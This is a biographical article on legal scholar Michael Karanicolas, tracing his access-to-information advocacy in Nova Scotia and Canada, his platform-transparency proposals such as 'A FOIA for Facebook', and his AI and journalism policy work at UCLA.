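# Michael Karanicolas: career and work, from the Centre for Law and Democracy to UCLA and Dalhousie

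## Who is Michael Karanicolas, and how did he begin in human rights law?

Michael Karanicolas is a Canadian lawyer and legal scholar who works on government transparency, free expression, online platforms and artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor at Dalhousie University's Schulich School of Law in Halifax, Nova Scotia, where he holds the James S. Palmer Chair in Public Policy and Law. Before becoming an academic, he spent about ten years as a human rights advocate, mostly with the Centre for Law and Democracy (CLD), a Halifax organisation that works on information and free-expression laws around the world.

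| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2011–2017 | Senior legal officer, Centre for Law and Democracy, Halifax |
| 2019–2021 | Wikimedia Fellow, Information Society Project, Yale Law School |
| 2021–2024 | First executive director, Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, UCLA |
| From January 2025 | Associate professor and James S. Palmer Chair, Dalhousie University |

The dates of the first three posts come from the Schulich School of Law's research directory, though its start date for the first may be a little late. According to an older biography on ICANNWiki, a reference site about internet governance, he was at CLD from spring 2010, when he was still a law student.

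He took a BA with honours at Queen's University in Ontario and then a law degree at Dalhousie, where he was in the class of 2011, according to the Schulich School of Law's *Michael Karanicolas Joins Schulich Law as James S. Palmer Chair* (2024). Some Dalhousie pages call the law degree an LLB and others a JD, the older and newer Canadian names for the same first degree in law. He won two prizes there, one in internet and media law and one in international law. He also has an LLM from the University of Toronto, which he probably took around 2019, shortly before or as he went to Yale. ICANNWiki's *Michael Karanicolas*, written after he left CLD in August 2017, lists only the first two degrees, and Dalhousie University's *Michael Karanicolas*, his staff profile, lists a 2019 Toronto graduate fellowship in innovation law and policy.

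### How a right-to-information law works

A right-to-information law lets people ask a public body for records it holds. Canadians usually call this "access to information", and Americans call it "freedom of information". Global News reported that in Nova Scotia it covers records such as internal emails, financial reports and contracts. In 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the right has constitutional protection because it flows from freedom of expression. That ruling is a starting point for the Centre for Law and Democracy's *Review of the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (2013), a critique of Nova Scotia's law.

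The province has since passed a replacement, which takes effect in April 2027. The Nova Scotia Legislature's *Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (2025), in the version the government introduced, is a fair specimen of how a request travels:

1. A person writes to the public body, pays an application fee (currently $5) and describes the record closely enough for someone who knows the topic to find it. The first three hours of staff work are free. After that the body may charge, up to its actual costs.
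2. The head of the body has 30 business days to answer and may take another 30 for reasons such as the sheer number of records. Anything longer needs the approval of the Information and Privacy Commissioner or the requester's consent. Silence past the deadline counts as a refusal.
3. Officials check the record against a list of exceptions, which protect such things as confidences from other governments and third parties' privacy. Some exceptions oblige them to withhold and others merely allow it. Where they can reasonably cut out the protected passages, they must release the rest.
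4. An official who refuses must normally give reasons and cite the section relied on. The requester then has 60 business days to ask the Commissioner for a review. The Commissioner can try mediation and can inspect the disputed records, though not legally privileged ones. Except where another person's private information is at stake, the public body has to prove that it may withhold the record.
5. The Commissioner writes a report with recommendations, and the head of the body has 30 business days to accept or reject them. A requester who still has no record can appeal to the Supreme Court of Nova Scotia, which considers the matter afresh and can order disclosure.

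Requesters may also skip the Commissioner and go straight to court, but few people will want to sue a government department over a file.

That is why advocates care about binding orders. If a commissioner can only recommend releasing a record, the requester has to pay for a court case when an official refuses to follow the recommendation. A binding order requires the official to release the record or persuade a judge to set the order aside. The Centre for Law and Democracy made this argument about the federal law in *Recommendations for Reforming Canada's Access to Information Act* (2016), adding that the prospect of an order would make officials more willing to settle in mediation.

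Limited evidence from Nova Scotia supported the same conclusion. By August 2013 the province's review officer, as the commissioner was then known, had posted seven public bodies' responses to her recommendations. Three had accepted them in full and four only in part. The review officer was ambivalent about stronger powers because she valued persuasion and publicity and worried about the expense of enforcing orders. CLD replied that most public bodies would obey a binding order, so she would seldom need to enforce one, and that the province could let sheriffs enforce her decisions without a separate court case.

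### The Centre for Law and Democracy and its demands

CLD was new when Karanicolas arrived. Fardy (2010) introduced it as a new organization in *New post; old business*, a blog post about a Halifax forum on access laws, and also introduced its executive director, Toby Mendel. Most of CLD's work has always been abroad, and Mendel (2025) acknowledged in *Nova Scotia*, a letter to the provincial legislature, that members might therefore never have heard of it.

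Its best-known tool is the RTI Rating, which it built with Access Info Europe, another human rights organisation. Assessors give a law up to 150 points for its provisions, under headings such as scope, request procedures, exceptions and appeals. Nova Scotia's law scored 85 in 2013, ranking seventh among Canada's fourteen federal, provincial and territorial laws. It would have tied with Honduras and Belize for 46th among the 93 countries then rated. According to the older biography on ICANNWiki, Karanicolas "played a central role in developing and applying" the method.

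The rating measures rules, so a government can improve its rank before it answers requests any faster. Canada ranked 58th in the world until May 2016, when the federal government issued a directive that waived every fee except the $5 application charge and instructed officials to release data in reusable formats where possible. Within weeks, Canada rose to 44th.

CLD used the rating to press for reform in Canada. Its 2013 review of Nova Scotia's law and its 2016 federal submission list no author, so credit for both belongs to CLD, although Karanicolas worked there at the time.

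In 2013 CLD wanted Nova Scotia to

- give the review officer power to make binding orders, and make her an officer of the legislature;
- narrow the exceptions so that officials could withhold a record only if its release would do harm;
- require disclosure whenever the public interest outweighed that harm, where the existing clause only said officials "may" disclose;
- cap the total response time at 60 days;
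- cover private organisations that perform public functions or take public money, to that extent.

Before the election, CLD asked every party to adopt the list. Stephen McNeil, the Liberal leader, responded by promising to make Nova Scotia the most transparent province in Canada. He won, but Donovan reported in *Nova Scotia's Access to Information improvements long overdue, group charges* that by 2014 McNeil thought the system was working fine, and that a year later the changes had still not come.

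CLD made its federal submission in June 2016, to a friendlier government. The Liberals had promised reform in the 2015 campaign, and their draft plan already included order-making power for the information commissioner, an end to most fees and a review of the law every five years. CLD supported all of that and also asked the government to abolish the application fee, apply a harm test and a public-interest test to every exception, extend the law to the prime minister's office, Parliament and the courts, and let foreigners file requests. The government planned to pass quick fixes first and hold a full review by 2018. CLD thought this wasteful after years of consultation, including a study by the information commissioner with 85 recommendations.

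Parliament gave the information commissioner the power to make orders in 2019, but a more recent federal proposal would narrow the Act. In June 2026 the commissioner, Caroline Maynard, warned that the proposal could put "entire swaths of government-held records" out of reach, according to The Canadian Press' *Bid to narrow transparency law 'a move in the wrong direction'* (2026).

Nova Scotia did not replace its access to information law until 2025. The Government of Nova Scotia's *Province Introduces Modernized Access, Privacy Legislation* (2025) described the bill as the first modernisation in 25 years and the result of extensive consultation, with more than 100 submissions. The Centre for Law and Democracy (CLD) agreed that the government had invited submissions in 2023, but complained that nobody outside the legislature had a chance to comment on the bill itself. The government tabled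 the bill on 26 September and it was law by 3 October, according to CLD's *Nova Scotia Rushes Through New Access to Information Act* (2025).

The bill as introduced gave CLD one clear win from the 2013 list by making the Commissioner an officer of the House of Assembly. But the Commissioner can still only make recommendations, the public-interest clause still uses the word "may", and there is no 60-day limit because the Commissioner can approve an extension of any length. The old Act remains in force until 1 April 2027. The current commissioner, David Nurse, expects the new one to reduce openness in at least one respect. Officials now release background information from cabinet files but can withhold anything that would reveal the substance of cabinet's discussions. Nurse told ministers that the new rules will shield cabinet records completely, according to Stevens (2026) in *N.S. privacy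 commissioner questions transparency around cabinet records*.

### His own work as an advocate

Sources on Karanicolas's foreign work for CLD show where he worked more clearly than how much he contributed. The Schulich School of Law credits him with leading law reform campaigns in more than 20 countries over his decade of advocacy, but does not name the countries or say which campaigns led to a new law. According to ICANNWiki, he worked in Myanmar, Indonesia, the Maldives, Malawi, Palestine, Afghanistan, Jordan and Pakistan, and took part in reform efforts in Canada, both federally and in four provinces.

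His testimony in Ottawa shows much more clearly how he argued. On 20 October 2016 he appeared for CLD before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, which was reviewing the Privacy Act, the law on how federal bodies handle personal information. According to the transcript (*Evidence*, 2016), he supported most of what the federal privacy commissioner had asked for. He wanted a rule that agencies collect only the personal information they need, partly for security. Hackers had recently stolen background checks on millions of American government employees, and he asked why anyone had been storing so much information. To people who say they have nothing to hide, he replied that nobody would give up freedom of religion just because they weren't religious.

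Karanicolas disagreed with the privacy commissioner on two points. The information commissioner wanted to narrow the Access to Information Act's exception for personal information, so that officials could withhold such information only where releasing it would be an unjustified invasion of privacy. The privacy commissioner opposed this, and also wanted the public interest in disclosure to prevail only when it "clearly" outweighed privacy. Karanicolas sided with the information commissioner. He said that a good deal of personal information is already public and harms nobody when released, and that the word "clearly" favoured privacy over access to information, when the two human rights deserved equal weight.

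The other was order-making power, on which he was more cautious than CLD's campaign for binding orders might suggest. He did not accept that the privacy commissioner should have the power merely because the information commissioner was to get it. The privacy commissioner also oversees private companies, and a company facing possible orders might "lawyer up" instead of cooperating. He did not claim to know whether that would happen, and said he would defer to the commissioner's judgement of what worked. The other witness, Vincent Gogolek of the B.C. Freedom of Information and Privacy Association, thought both commissioners should have the power. British Columbia's commissioner already issued orders to businesses, and Gogolek described one, to an insurer, that had helped change the company's practice nationwide.

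In response to members' questions, he also discussed internet companies. He called the consent model of privacy broken because nobody reads terms of service, so lawyers draft them as broadly as they like, which makes them even less worth reading. Asked about threats against a journalist on Twitter, Karanicolas said the police should take such threats more seriously, but platforms should be free to moderate heavily or lightly so long as users had a choice of platforms. He distrusted governments that pressure companies to remove speech for them, and gave South Korea as an example. When Facebook removes a post, its author has no protection comparable to the ability to appeal a state ban on speech. At Yale he would propose borrowing rules from information law to help fill that gap.

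He was soon back before the same committee for CLD, on a panel with a privacy scholar and a civil liberties advocate.

### The Right to Know Coalition, the columns and the years before Yale

Alongside his paid work, Karanicolas was president of the Right to Know Coalition of Nova Scotia, a volunteer group that lobbied for better access to government records. The Coast, a Halifax newspaper, reported that Darce Fardy founded the group after eleven years as the province's review officer, where he made non-binding recommendations that agencies often ignored. Fardy was still president in 2010. Karanicolas held the position by September 2015, when the coalition issued a statement about long delays, excessive fees and overused exceptions. He told Donovan that the aim was to remind Nova Scotians of the promises politicians had made to them.

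CLD also signed that statement, and the two groups had similar aims, but he kept his roles in them separate. When a reader of The Coast asked why a coalition article was unsigned, he replied that he had written it with Paul Conrod and Charles Inglis, and that his employer did not let him make press statements for others. His share of the coalition's unsigned writing is therefore hard to separate from theirs.

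Karanicolas wrote his own columns for The Coast, several of them in 2018, after he had left CLD. In one, he collected ways officials can keep a record secret while technically obeying the law. When a union asked Dalhousie University how many full-time and part-time teachers it had employed over the past decade, the university wanted $55,000 for an estimated 1,845 hours of work. A journalist in Cape Breton who asked for the expenses of a mayor and five municipal employees was quoted $42,804.50. A federal request for files from a police corruption investigation had an estimated wait of 80 years.

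Some records never existed. McNeil, by then premier, had told reporters that he preferred the telephone for sensitive business because it left nothing for the public to request. He had dismissed the information commissioner's proposal to legally require officials to document their deliberations, but Karanicolas supported it. Karanicolas argued that drafters of transparency laws, like drafters of the tax code, should assume that people will try to cheat.

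He also wrote about privacy. That year the province's website for information requests had a data breach, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported his complaint, as coalition president, that Nova Scotia was relying on 25-year-old laws from the early days of the commercial internet. *Michael Karanicolas*, his author page at The Coast, has columns on that breach, on a pharmacy manager who snooped in a provincial drug database, on public money for journalism and on professors' freedom of speech.

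He wrote the columns between his time at CLD and Yale, and did some of his consulting then too. ICANNWiki lists him, after August 2017, as Canada researcher for the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments publish action plans for greater openness. Canada's 2016–2018 plan included its access-to-information reforms, a subject he already knew. He also volunteered at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. He represented North America on the executive committee of its non-commercial users, co-chaired a working party on human rights and was rapporteur for a group on ICANN's own transparency. The Schulich School of Law says he has also consulted for UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, and for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, but it gives no dates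 or subjects.

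## What did he work on at Yale's Information Society Project?

In 2019 Karanicolas moved from advocacy to a research post at Yale Law School's Information Society Project (ISP), which studies law and technology. He was its Wikimedia Fellow until 2021 and led the Wikimedia/Yale Law School Initiative on Intermediaries and Information. According to the Schulich School of Law, he remains an affiliated fellow of the ISP.

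The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, had announced the initiative with the ISP in July 2017 and paid for much of it. In the job it advertised, the fellow would start by advocating the "right to link", the freedom to link to other websites without legal risk. The fellow would then move on to academic events, work on new laws and policies, and broader research on intermediary liability (Wikimedia Foundation, 2017).

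### Intermediary liability and Wikipedia

The law of intermediary liability determines when services that carry or host other people's speech online, such as Facebook, Google's search engine and Wikipedia, are legally responsible for it. Suppose a volunteer falsely writes in a Wikipedia article that a local politician took bribes. The politician can sue the volunteer, if the volunteer can be identified. In the United States, the politician generally can't sue the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, for defamation, because a 1996 statute known as Section 230 protects websites from liability for their users' posts. In a country with weaker protection, a court might hold the foundation liable if it received a complaint and left the sentence up. The foundation's safest course would then be to delete anything people complained about, even if it was true.

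The foundation therefore has a direct stake in the subject. Volunteers make tens of thousands of edits to its sites every hour, and its lawyers considered it nearly impossible for staff to judge them all. They also called it a form of censorship when governments go after the host because the speaker is harder to reach. In *Wikipedia and Intermediary Immunity*, Rogers also argued for the foundation that immunity leaves the volunteers free to run the encyclopedia themselves, and that they are good at weeding out false information.

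Karanicolas wrote mostly about platforms' power over speech and governments' attempts to use that power, rather than simply defending the immunity in which the sponsor had so much at stake. He had started on this subject before he took over the initiative. In May 2019 the initiative, then under Tiffany Li, published a set of short essays by scholars and practitioners. In *Introducing 'New Controversies in Intermediary Liability Law'*, Li listed his contribution as a warning about privatised censorship.

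### The essay series of 2020 and 2021

Under Karanicolas, the initiative published a series in 2020 on content moderation in the Global South, written by academics, activists and journalists who dealt with the consequences of platforms' decisions. He gave them a fair amount of freedom but asked them to suggest improvements, particularly in how platforms moderate content, consult local communities and explain themselves.

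Most public argument about social media concerned American democracy. In *Moderate globally, impact locally*, which introduced the series, Karanicolas (2020) replied that moderation can matter more in countries where people have little access to traditional media, because a few platforms then have a near-monopoly over public debate. Platforms there may help set off a pogrom if they ignore hate speech, or destroy evidence of war crimes if they remove "terrorist propaganda" too eagerly.

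He divided the blame between governments and companies. Governments hand the policing of speech to platforms and demand that they remove material ranging from risqué photographs of the Thai king to insults to Turkey's founder. Some of these demands rest on local law, but platforms make most removals under their own guidelines, which he called vague and hard to understand. People in Myanmar or Uganda also find it much harder than Americans to reach the staff who make these decisions. When platforms hire abroad, he wrote, they tend to choose people with connections to those in power. He thought the Israeli government had an easier time getting through to Facebook than Palestinian journalists did. He conceded that the companies have a hard job, since they try to offer roughly the same service in countries whose laws and morals conflict.

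The second series, 107 pages long, was about what governments could do about misinformation short of making it a crime. Karanicolas edited it and chose the papers from an open call. *Tackling the "Fake" Without Harming the "News"* (Karanicolas, Maréchal and colleagues, 2021) starts from the premise that broad criminal bans on "fake news" conflict with international human rights standards, but that misinformation does real harm and governments need some other response. Each contributor wrote with one country in mind, but the editors favoured ideas that might work elsewhere. Lisa Macpherson of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, proposed a "Superfund for the Internet", named after the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites.

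### "A FOIA for Facebook"

His best-developed proposal from this period was to hold a private company to the right-to-information rules he had promoted at CLD. The St. Louis University Law Journal published it in November 2021, after he had moved to UCLA.

Platforms were already publishing a good deal about themselves. In May 2021, Facebook (2021) opened a Transparency Center, a website with information on how it enforced its rules. But with such self-reporting, the company chooses what to disclose. Karanicolas (2021) observed in *A FOIA for Facebook* that platforms' idea of transparency reflects a natural wish to manage how the public sees them, and that different outsiders need different information. An election monitor and a parent worried about teenagers' mental health, for example, are unlikely to want the same figures.

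Platforms had begun to take responsibility for whether the content they hosted and amplified was true, and Karanicolas argued that this justified moving them from self-reporting to a "quasi-governmental standard". For example, if a health ministry decided which claims about a COVID-19 vaccine people could read, citizens would expect to see its rules and evidence. A company that makes the same decision for a large part of the public has similar power, so by this reasoning it should be similarly open.

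The analogy is open to doubt, because newspapers also judge what is true, yet nobody can file an information request with an editor. Facebook also cannot tax or imprison anyone. His 2020 essay probably gives a better reason for treating Facebook differently, which is that people in some countries have almost no alternative to it. If a duty depends on judging truth, a company can also avoid the duty by no longer judging. In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, though it still removes some posts and decides how widely others spread.

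Karanicolas wanted Facebook to be "open by default", releasing information unless it had a good reason to withhold it. In a column for The Coast, he had listed the phrase among politicians' buzzwords and told readers to look for the exceptions in the fine print. His proposal therefore adds a procedure for requests from the public and a partly independent "Facebook Transparency Board". The board would oversee the company's disclosure decisions, as an information commission does for a government, and promote openness more generally.

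An imaginary request shows how the parts would fit together. The details here follow ordinary information laws, which were his model.

1. A journalist in Nairobi wants to know how Facebook handles Swahili posts about vaccines. She looks first at what the company has already published and finds only worldwide totals.
2. She asks for the instructions given to Swahili-speaking moderators, and for the number of vaccine posts they removed and later restored. Facebook has to find the records and start from the assumption that she may have them.
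3. Staff check for reasons to withhold. They black out moderators' names and a passage that would help spammers evade detection, and send her the rest of the instructions. They refuse to release the numbers, calling them commercially sensitive.
4. She complains to the Transparency Board. It inspects the figures, asks Facebook what harm their release would do, and finds the answer unconvincing.
5. Facebook releases the numbers, or it defies the board.

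The last step matters most. In Nova Scotia, someone whose request the government refuses can at least go to court. A journalist relying on a company's own policy probably couldn't, so a board that could only make recommendations would leave her worse off than the Nova Scotia requester.

Facebook already had an Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about particular posts. Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation, thought it could give users a right to fair procedure. In its first months, the board took 13 cases and made more than 40 recommendations. It could tell the journalist whether Facebook was right to remove one post, but she wants to know about thousands of removals.

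Karanicolas could point to precedents for information requests to a private body. His chief example was ICANN, the private non-profit domain-name body where he had volunteered. Its Documentary Information Disclosure Policy lets outsiders ask for its records. On CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, he had also written about ICANN's public comment periods and the temptation for any institution to ask for views and then do what it wanted anyway. ICANN is an imperfect match for Facebook because it exists to perform a public function and does not sell advertising.

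South Africa has a legal precedent that lets a person request records from a private body, but only by showing that the records are needed to exercise or protect a right (Peltz-Steele, 2019, *Access to Information in the Private Sector*). This is narrower than "open by default", under which the journalist in Nairobi would not have to give a reason.

### Objections to the scheme

Many of a platform's records are about its users, and the police can read anything it releases to the public. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Defending Data* (2023) found a significant risk of police access in the United States even when platforms share data only with researchers. Under the "third-party doctrine", people can lose constitutional protection for information they have given to someone else, and the statute on stored communications has gaps. Blacking out names would be enough for most requests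 for rules, internal studies or totals, but it would not make large sets of posts safe to release, since the words often identify the writer.

Companies can also use privacy as an excuse to withhold data. They have told researchers that European data protection law is too unclear for them to share data safely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Keys to the Kingdom* noted that they have another reason for caution, because the data might bring criticism and regulation. This supports Karanicolas's idea of a separate board, because someone other than the company should decide whether a privacy claim is genuine.

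Trade secrets are harder to handle. A government that withholds a trade secret is usually protecting another business, while Facebook would be protecting itself, and the ranking system that outsiders most want to understand is also among its most valuable secrets. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2019 identified secrecy exemptions as an obstacle to extending the right of access to technology companies. CLD's usual remedy for governments is a harm test with a public interest override. This could work for Facebook too, but only if the board could see the secret and overrule the company.

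Cost is another problem. According to figures Karanicolas quoted in 2020, people posted 510,000 comments on Facebook every minute, and even a tiny fraction of those users could overwhelm an information office with requests. High fees would reduce the number of requests, but he had attacked that tactic in his Nova Scotia columns. Facebook can afford a large office, but smaller companies can't. Keller (2022) brought up the burden on them in *Statement of Daphne Keller*, her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee about platform transparency. She had worked on transparency reports at Google and advised smaller platforms on theirs. A law could exempt companies below a certain size.

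A law imposing the scheme might also be unconstitutional in the United States. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California probably could not require platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Handing over an existing document on request is arguably different from writing a report on a contested subject, but a company would surely dispute this in court. Facebook could avoid the problem by adopting the scheme voluntarily, on the ICANN model, but it could then abandon the scheme whenever the requests became embarrassing.

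### Access to platform data since then

The record of voluntary access is discouraging. In *The World's Growing Information Black Box*, Faust and Arnaudo (2025) described a golden age of independent research that has ended. Fact-checkers can no longer use CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on Facebook, and researchers have lost free access to Twitter's data.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying risks such as disinformation and threats to fundamental rights. A further legal act sets out who qualifies and how they apply. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) called the law the most ambitious attempt so far to close the information gap between platforms and society. Vetting eases the privacy problem because a regulator knows who has the data, but it also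 excludes the journalist in Nairobi unless she can find a qualified researcher interested in the same question.

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, drafted a similar plan for the United States, under which the Federal Trade Commission would approve university research projects, according to Tech Policy Press' *Stanford Professor Proposes Platform Transparency and Accountability Act*. The country still has no such general law, and Thompson (2026) argued for a uniform standard in March 2026. A January 2025 Washington Post essay, which Harvard's Shorenstein Center republished, came closer to Karanicolas's idea. It called for a "FOIA-like system for Big Tech" in which researchers, journalists and policymakers could file requests within set public-interest categories.

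### "Authoritarianism as a Service"

More openness helps little if the government itself is directing the removals. In *Subverting Democracy to Save Democracy*, Karanicolas had already described the methods his own country, Canada, used against "fake news" as "extra-constitutional". In June 2022 he turned to India, a much more forceful example, in *Authoritarianism as a Service*, an article for the Indian Journal of Law & Technology.

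India had replaced its rules for intermediaries in February 2021. Among the reasons to act, Lawfare mentioned court cases over the spread of sexual abuse imagery and offline harm linked to disinformation. The new rules put extra duties on social media companies with more than 5 million registered users in India. According to ITIF's *India's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025), these companies must appoint compliance officers who live in the country, use automated tools to detect content, publish monthly reports and be able to identify who first sent a message. EFF, an American digital rights group, says the government can also extend these duties to other intermediaries if it sees a material risk to, for instance, public order or state security.

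Karanicolas concentrated on the safe harbour, the legal protection that a platform keeps only while it follows the rules. A platform that loses it may have to answer in court for what its users post, so it has a strong motive to remove anything officials dislike. A critic could challenge a direct government ban on a post under the constitution, but such a challenge is much harder when a company takes the post down. He argued that the rules turn private moderation into a "cudgel" against the government's critics.

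He acknowledged that India did not invent "jawboning", the lawyers' term for official pressure on private companies, but he thought it had gone much further than any comparable democracy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later reached a compatible conclusion from interviews and documents. It found that India's government had more leverage over platforms than Thailand's because of India's huge market and sweeping legal powers.

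He still thought India could become a world leader in making platforms accountable to the public, if it put human rights and democracy at the centre of its reforms. The government has since tightened control instead. By early 2026 it had sharply cut the time platforms have to remove content, and in late March it proposed further amendments. Lakra (2026), in *Further on the Road to Control*, expects these amendments to extend the executive's control over speech and weaken fact-checking.

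## What did he do as the first executive director of UCLA's technology law institute?

Karanicolas moved to Los Angeles in 2021 to run the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy (ITLP), which the university's law and engineering schools had founded the year before. The institute began with a five-year, $10.25 million grant from the Charles Koch Foundation, the philanthropist Brad Jones, and the family foundations of the Troeshes and of Anthony and Jeanne Pritzker, according to UCLA School of Law's *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (2020). The Koch foundation contributed $4 million, according to its *UCLA Brings Together Engineering and Law Scholars* (2020).

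The institute's first directors, professors John Villasenor and Richard Re, were especially interested in algorithms in criminal justice. In *New institute explores implications of modern technology on public policy* (Oruganti, 2020), Re said the institute would study whether judges who use algorithms hand down fair sentences. Karanicolas, the first executive director, later told state senators that he had established the institute's mission. He wanted research that would help make new technologies "socially beneficial, equitable, and accountable", according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2023). By 2023 he led the institute with two faculty co-directors, Villasenor and the intellectual property scholar Mark McKenna.

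He left at the end of 2024, about when the founding grant was due to run out. UCLA had started advertising for a successor that August, at an estimated salary of $170,000 to $215,000 (UCLA, 2024). In May 2025 it chose Julia Powles, a law professor from the University of Western Australia, after a worldwide search, according to UCLA School of Law's *Julia Powles joins the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy* (2025).

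### Teaching and research

From autumn 2023, UCLA law students could formally specialise in technology law, and the first to do so graduated in 2024. The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy's *Annual Report 2023-24* also lists ethics courses for engineers, a week of careers events that drew 90 students, and lunchtime talks. Karanicolas taught first-year engineering students himself, although he told senators that his training was in law.

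The Information Policy Lab was a small class in which law students did policy research for use outside the university. An early project produced a guide to laws that might make online platforms support journalism. In 2023–24, Melodi Dincer, the institute's policy fellow, co-taught the lab's 12 students. They wrote papers on the privacy, moderation and governance problems of extended reality, the umbrella term for virtual and augmented reality.

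Moderation is harder in a shared virtual room than on Facebook. A platform can delete an abusive post after someone reports it, but abuse shouted in a virtual room has done its harm before anyone can report it. In January 2024, Karanicolas gave a talk about the technology's potential and the danger of leaving it without effective moderation.

Much of the institute's other research that year belonged to affiliated faculty and students:

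| Project, 2023–24 | Who did the work | Karanicolas's part |
|---|---|---|
| AI disinformation in local elections with little press coverage | Two student researchers, with the non-profit Report for America | Supervisor |
| Tools for enforcing privacy law | Yuan Tian (UCLA) and Yinzhi Cao (Johns Hopkins), with the institute | Probably a co-investigator |
| Detecting false statements in AI-written text | Nanyun Peng, computer scientist | None recorded |
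| Watermarks that help prove an image is authentic | Yuan Tian, engineer | None recorded |
| Ways to charge platforms to support news | Alessia Zornetta, doctoral fellow, and Thomas Ash, economist | None recorded |

The National Science Foundation paid for the privacy project. Regulators usually investigate a company after something has gone wrong, but Tian and Cao wanted to build machine-learning tools that could check many companies' compliance before a breach. Karanicolas told senators in February 2024 that he was a co-investigator on machine-learning projects with computer scientists, and the privacy project was most likely one of them.

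In spring 2024 the institute also expected $1 million from the settlement of a lawsuit over Google's storage of people's location data. Courts sometimes give part of a settlement to organisations that work on the issue in the case, because splitting it among millions of users would leave each with very little. Centres at Harvard, Yale and Georgetown were also listed to receive money. It is unclear whether UCLA ever received its share.

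### Who should pay for journalism?

On 5 December 2023, the California Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on digital news at UCLA's law school, and Karanicolas gave the opening overview. California was considering the Journalism Preservation Act, a bill to make companies such as Google and Meta pay news publishers.

He started with the collapse of local news, saying that the United States had lost nearly 2,900 newspapers and 43,000 journalists' jobs since 2005. He blamed this partly on the platforms' growing control of advertising and people's attention. He accepted that their share of the blame was open to debate and mentioned media consolidation as another possible cause. Courtney Radsch, who also had a fellowship at the institute, was less hesitant at the same hearing and blamed laws that favour technology platforms over the press, according to Open Markets Institute's *CJL Director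 Courtney Radsch Testifies Before California Senate Judiciary Committee*.

Karanicolas would not endorse or oppose any bill. He asked senators to consider how a profit-seeking company would respond to one. If news snippets cost a platform money and pictures of your dog are free, he said, the platform will show more dog pictures. He recalled that when a platform in France stopped carrying news in response to a copyright law, the competition regulator fined it. California could not copy that remedy, but he thought the example showed why legislators might need several measures at once. The students' guide compared four kinds of measures, based on competition law, intellectual property, subsidies and transparency.

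He also worried about journalists' incentives, since a newspaper that had just negotiated a payment from Google would still be expected to investigate the company. He thought a formula written into law was better than negotiation, provided legislators could work out a fair price.

He was less convincing on whether platforms would drop news. He called a complete withdrawal impractical in California and said it had never been practical in Canada either. Thomas Umberg, the committee's chair, pointed out that Meta had done it there. Meta had been blocking news for Canadian users since August.

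The bill passed Umberg's committee in 2024. It would have applied to platforms with annual sales or a market value of at least $550 billion, or more than a billion monthly users, according to Courthouse News' *Journalism preservation bill advances through California Legislature*. That August its sponsor dropped it in exchange for a deal in which Google and the state promised close to $250 million over five years, some of it for an AI programme. The deal was a negotiated payment, the arrangement Karanicolas had liked less.

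### Government use of AI

He testified again on 21 February 2024, in Sacramento, to two Senate committees considering how state agencies should use AI. The governor had issued an executive order on the subject the previous September. According to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), Karanicolas thought California should welcome the technology because public agencies are always short of resources. He also thought engineers could correct a biased system more easily than a biased official. But these systems learn from past data, so they also tend to repeat past patterns.

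His main recommendations were that California should

- hold public agencies to higher standards of transparency and ethics than private companies, because their decisions have more effect on people's rights;
- require agencies to disclose their use of AI, as a first step but not a complete solution;
- write rules for particular uses instead of trying to "boil the ocean" with one law for all AI, and revise them as the technology changes;
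- consult the communities a system affects, who may notice bad results even when an audit finds nothing wrong;
- compare each system with human decision-makers and let it fail if it does worse.

The last item is harder than it sounds because, as Karanicolas warned, people who have put a lot of money into a system may not allow it to fail.

He also made an unusual suggestion about due process, the rules that protect people when government makes decisions about them. Officials generally have to give reasons and allow a review. Karanicolas said legislators should ask what each requirement is for before applying it to machines. If a state agency turns down an application for unemployment benefits, a human official's reasons help the applicant spot a mistake and prepare an appeal. A program could satisfy the same rule with a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision,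 which wouldn't help the applicant. The risk in his approach is that an agency could use it to drop an inconvenient safeguard by claiming that software serves the same purpose.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor on the same panel, made more specific proposals for California: shared computing for researchers, more technical staff in government and a system for reporting harmful AI incidents. Karanicolas agreed that government needed more technical staff, and added that someone who designs software to catch suspicious trading might then sell that knowledge to the banks under investigation.

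Bill Dodd, who co-chaired the hearing, also wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024), on the state's use of generative AI. The Senate passed it 38–0, and the governor signed it that September. State agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about services must now tell them so and explain how to reach a human employee. Karanicolas had recommended narrow rules for particular uses, and this is one, but it mostly requires disclosure, which he had called insufficient. Nothing indicates that his testimony changed the bill.

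At the hearing he mentioned a year-long project for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body he had consulted for. The project led to *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report he completed that December on how agencies use AI to find and pursue violations of their rules. ACUS drew on the report and cited him in a formal recommendation, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), in which it weighed cheaper and more consistent enforcement against the loss of human judgement. Agencies do not have to follow the recommendation, but it shows his research reaching government more clearly than either California hearing does.

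### Two articles he didn't write, and an interview he gave

The institute's annual report credits Karanicolas with two articles on AI in national publications in early 2024, but journalists wrote both. Brian Contreras quoted him in one of them, Scientific American's *Tougher AI Policies Could Protect Taylor Swift—And Everyone Else—From Deepfakes*. Karanicolas told Contreras that the neatest answer to sexual deepfakes would be policies that encourage AI companies to behave responsibly, but that companies rarely respond to anything except coercive regulation.

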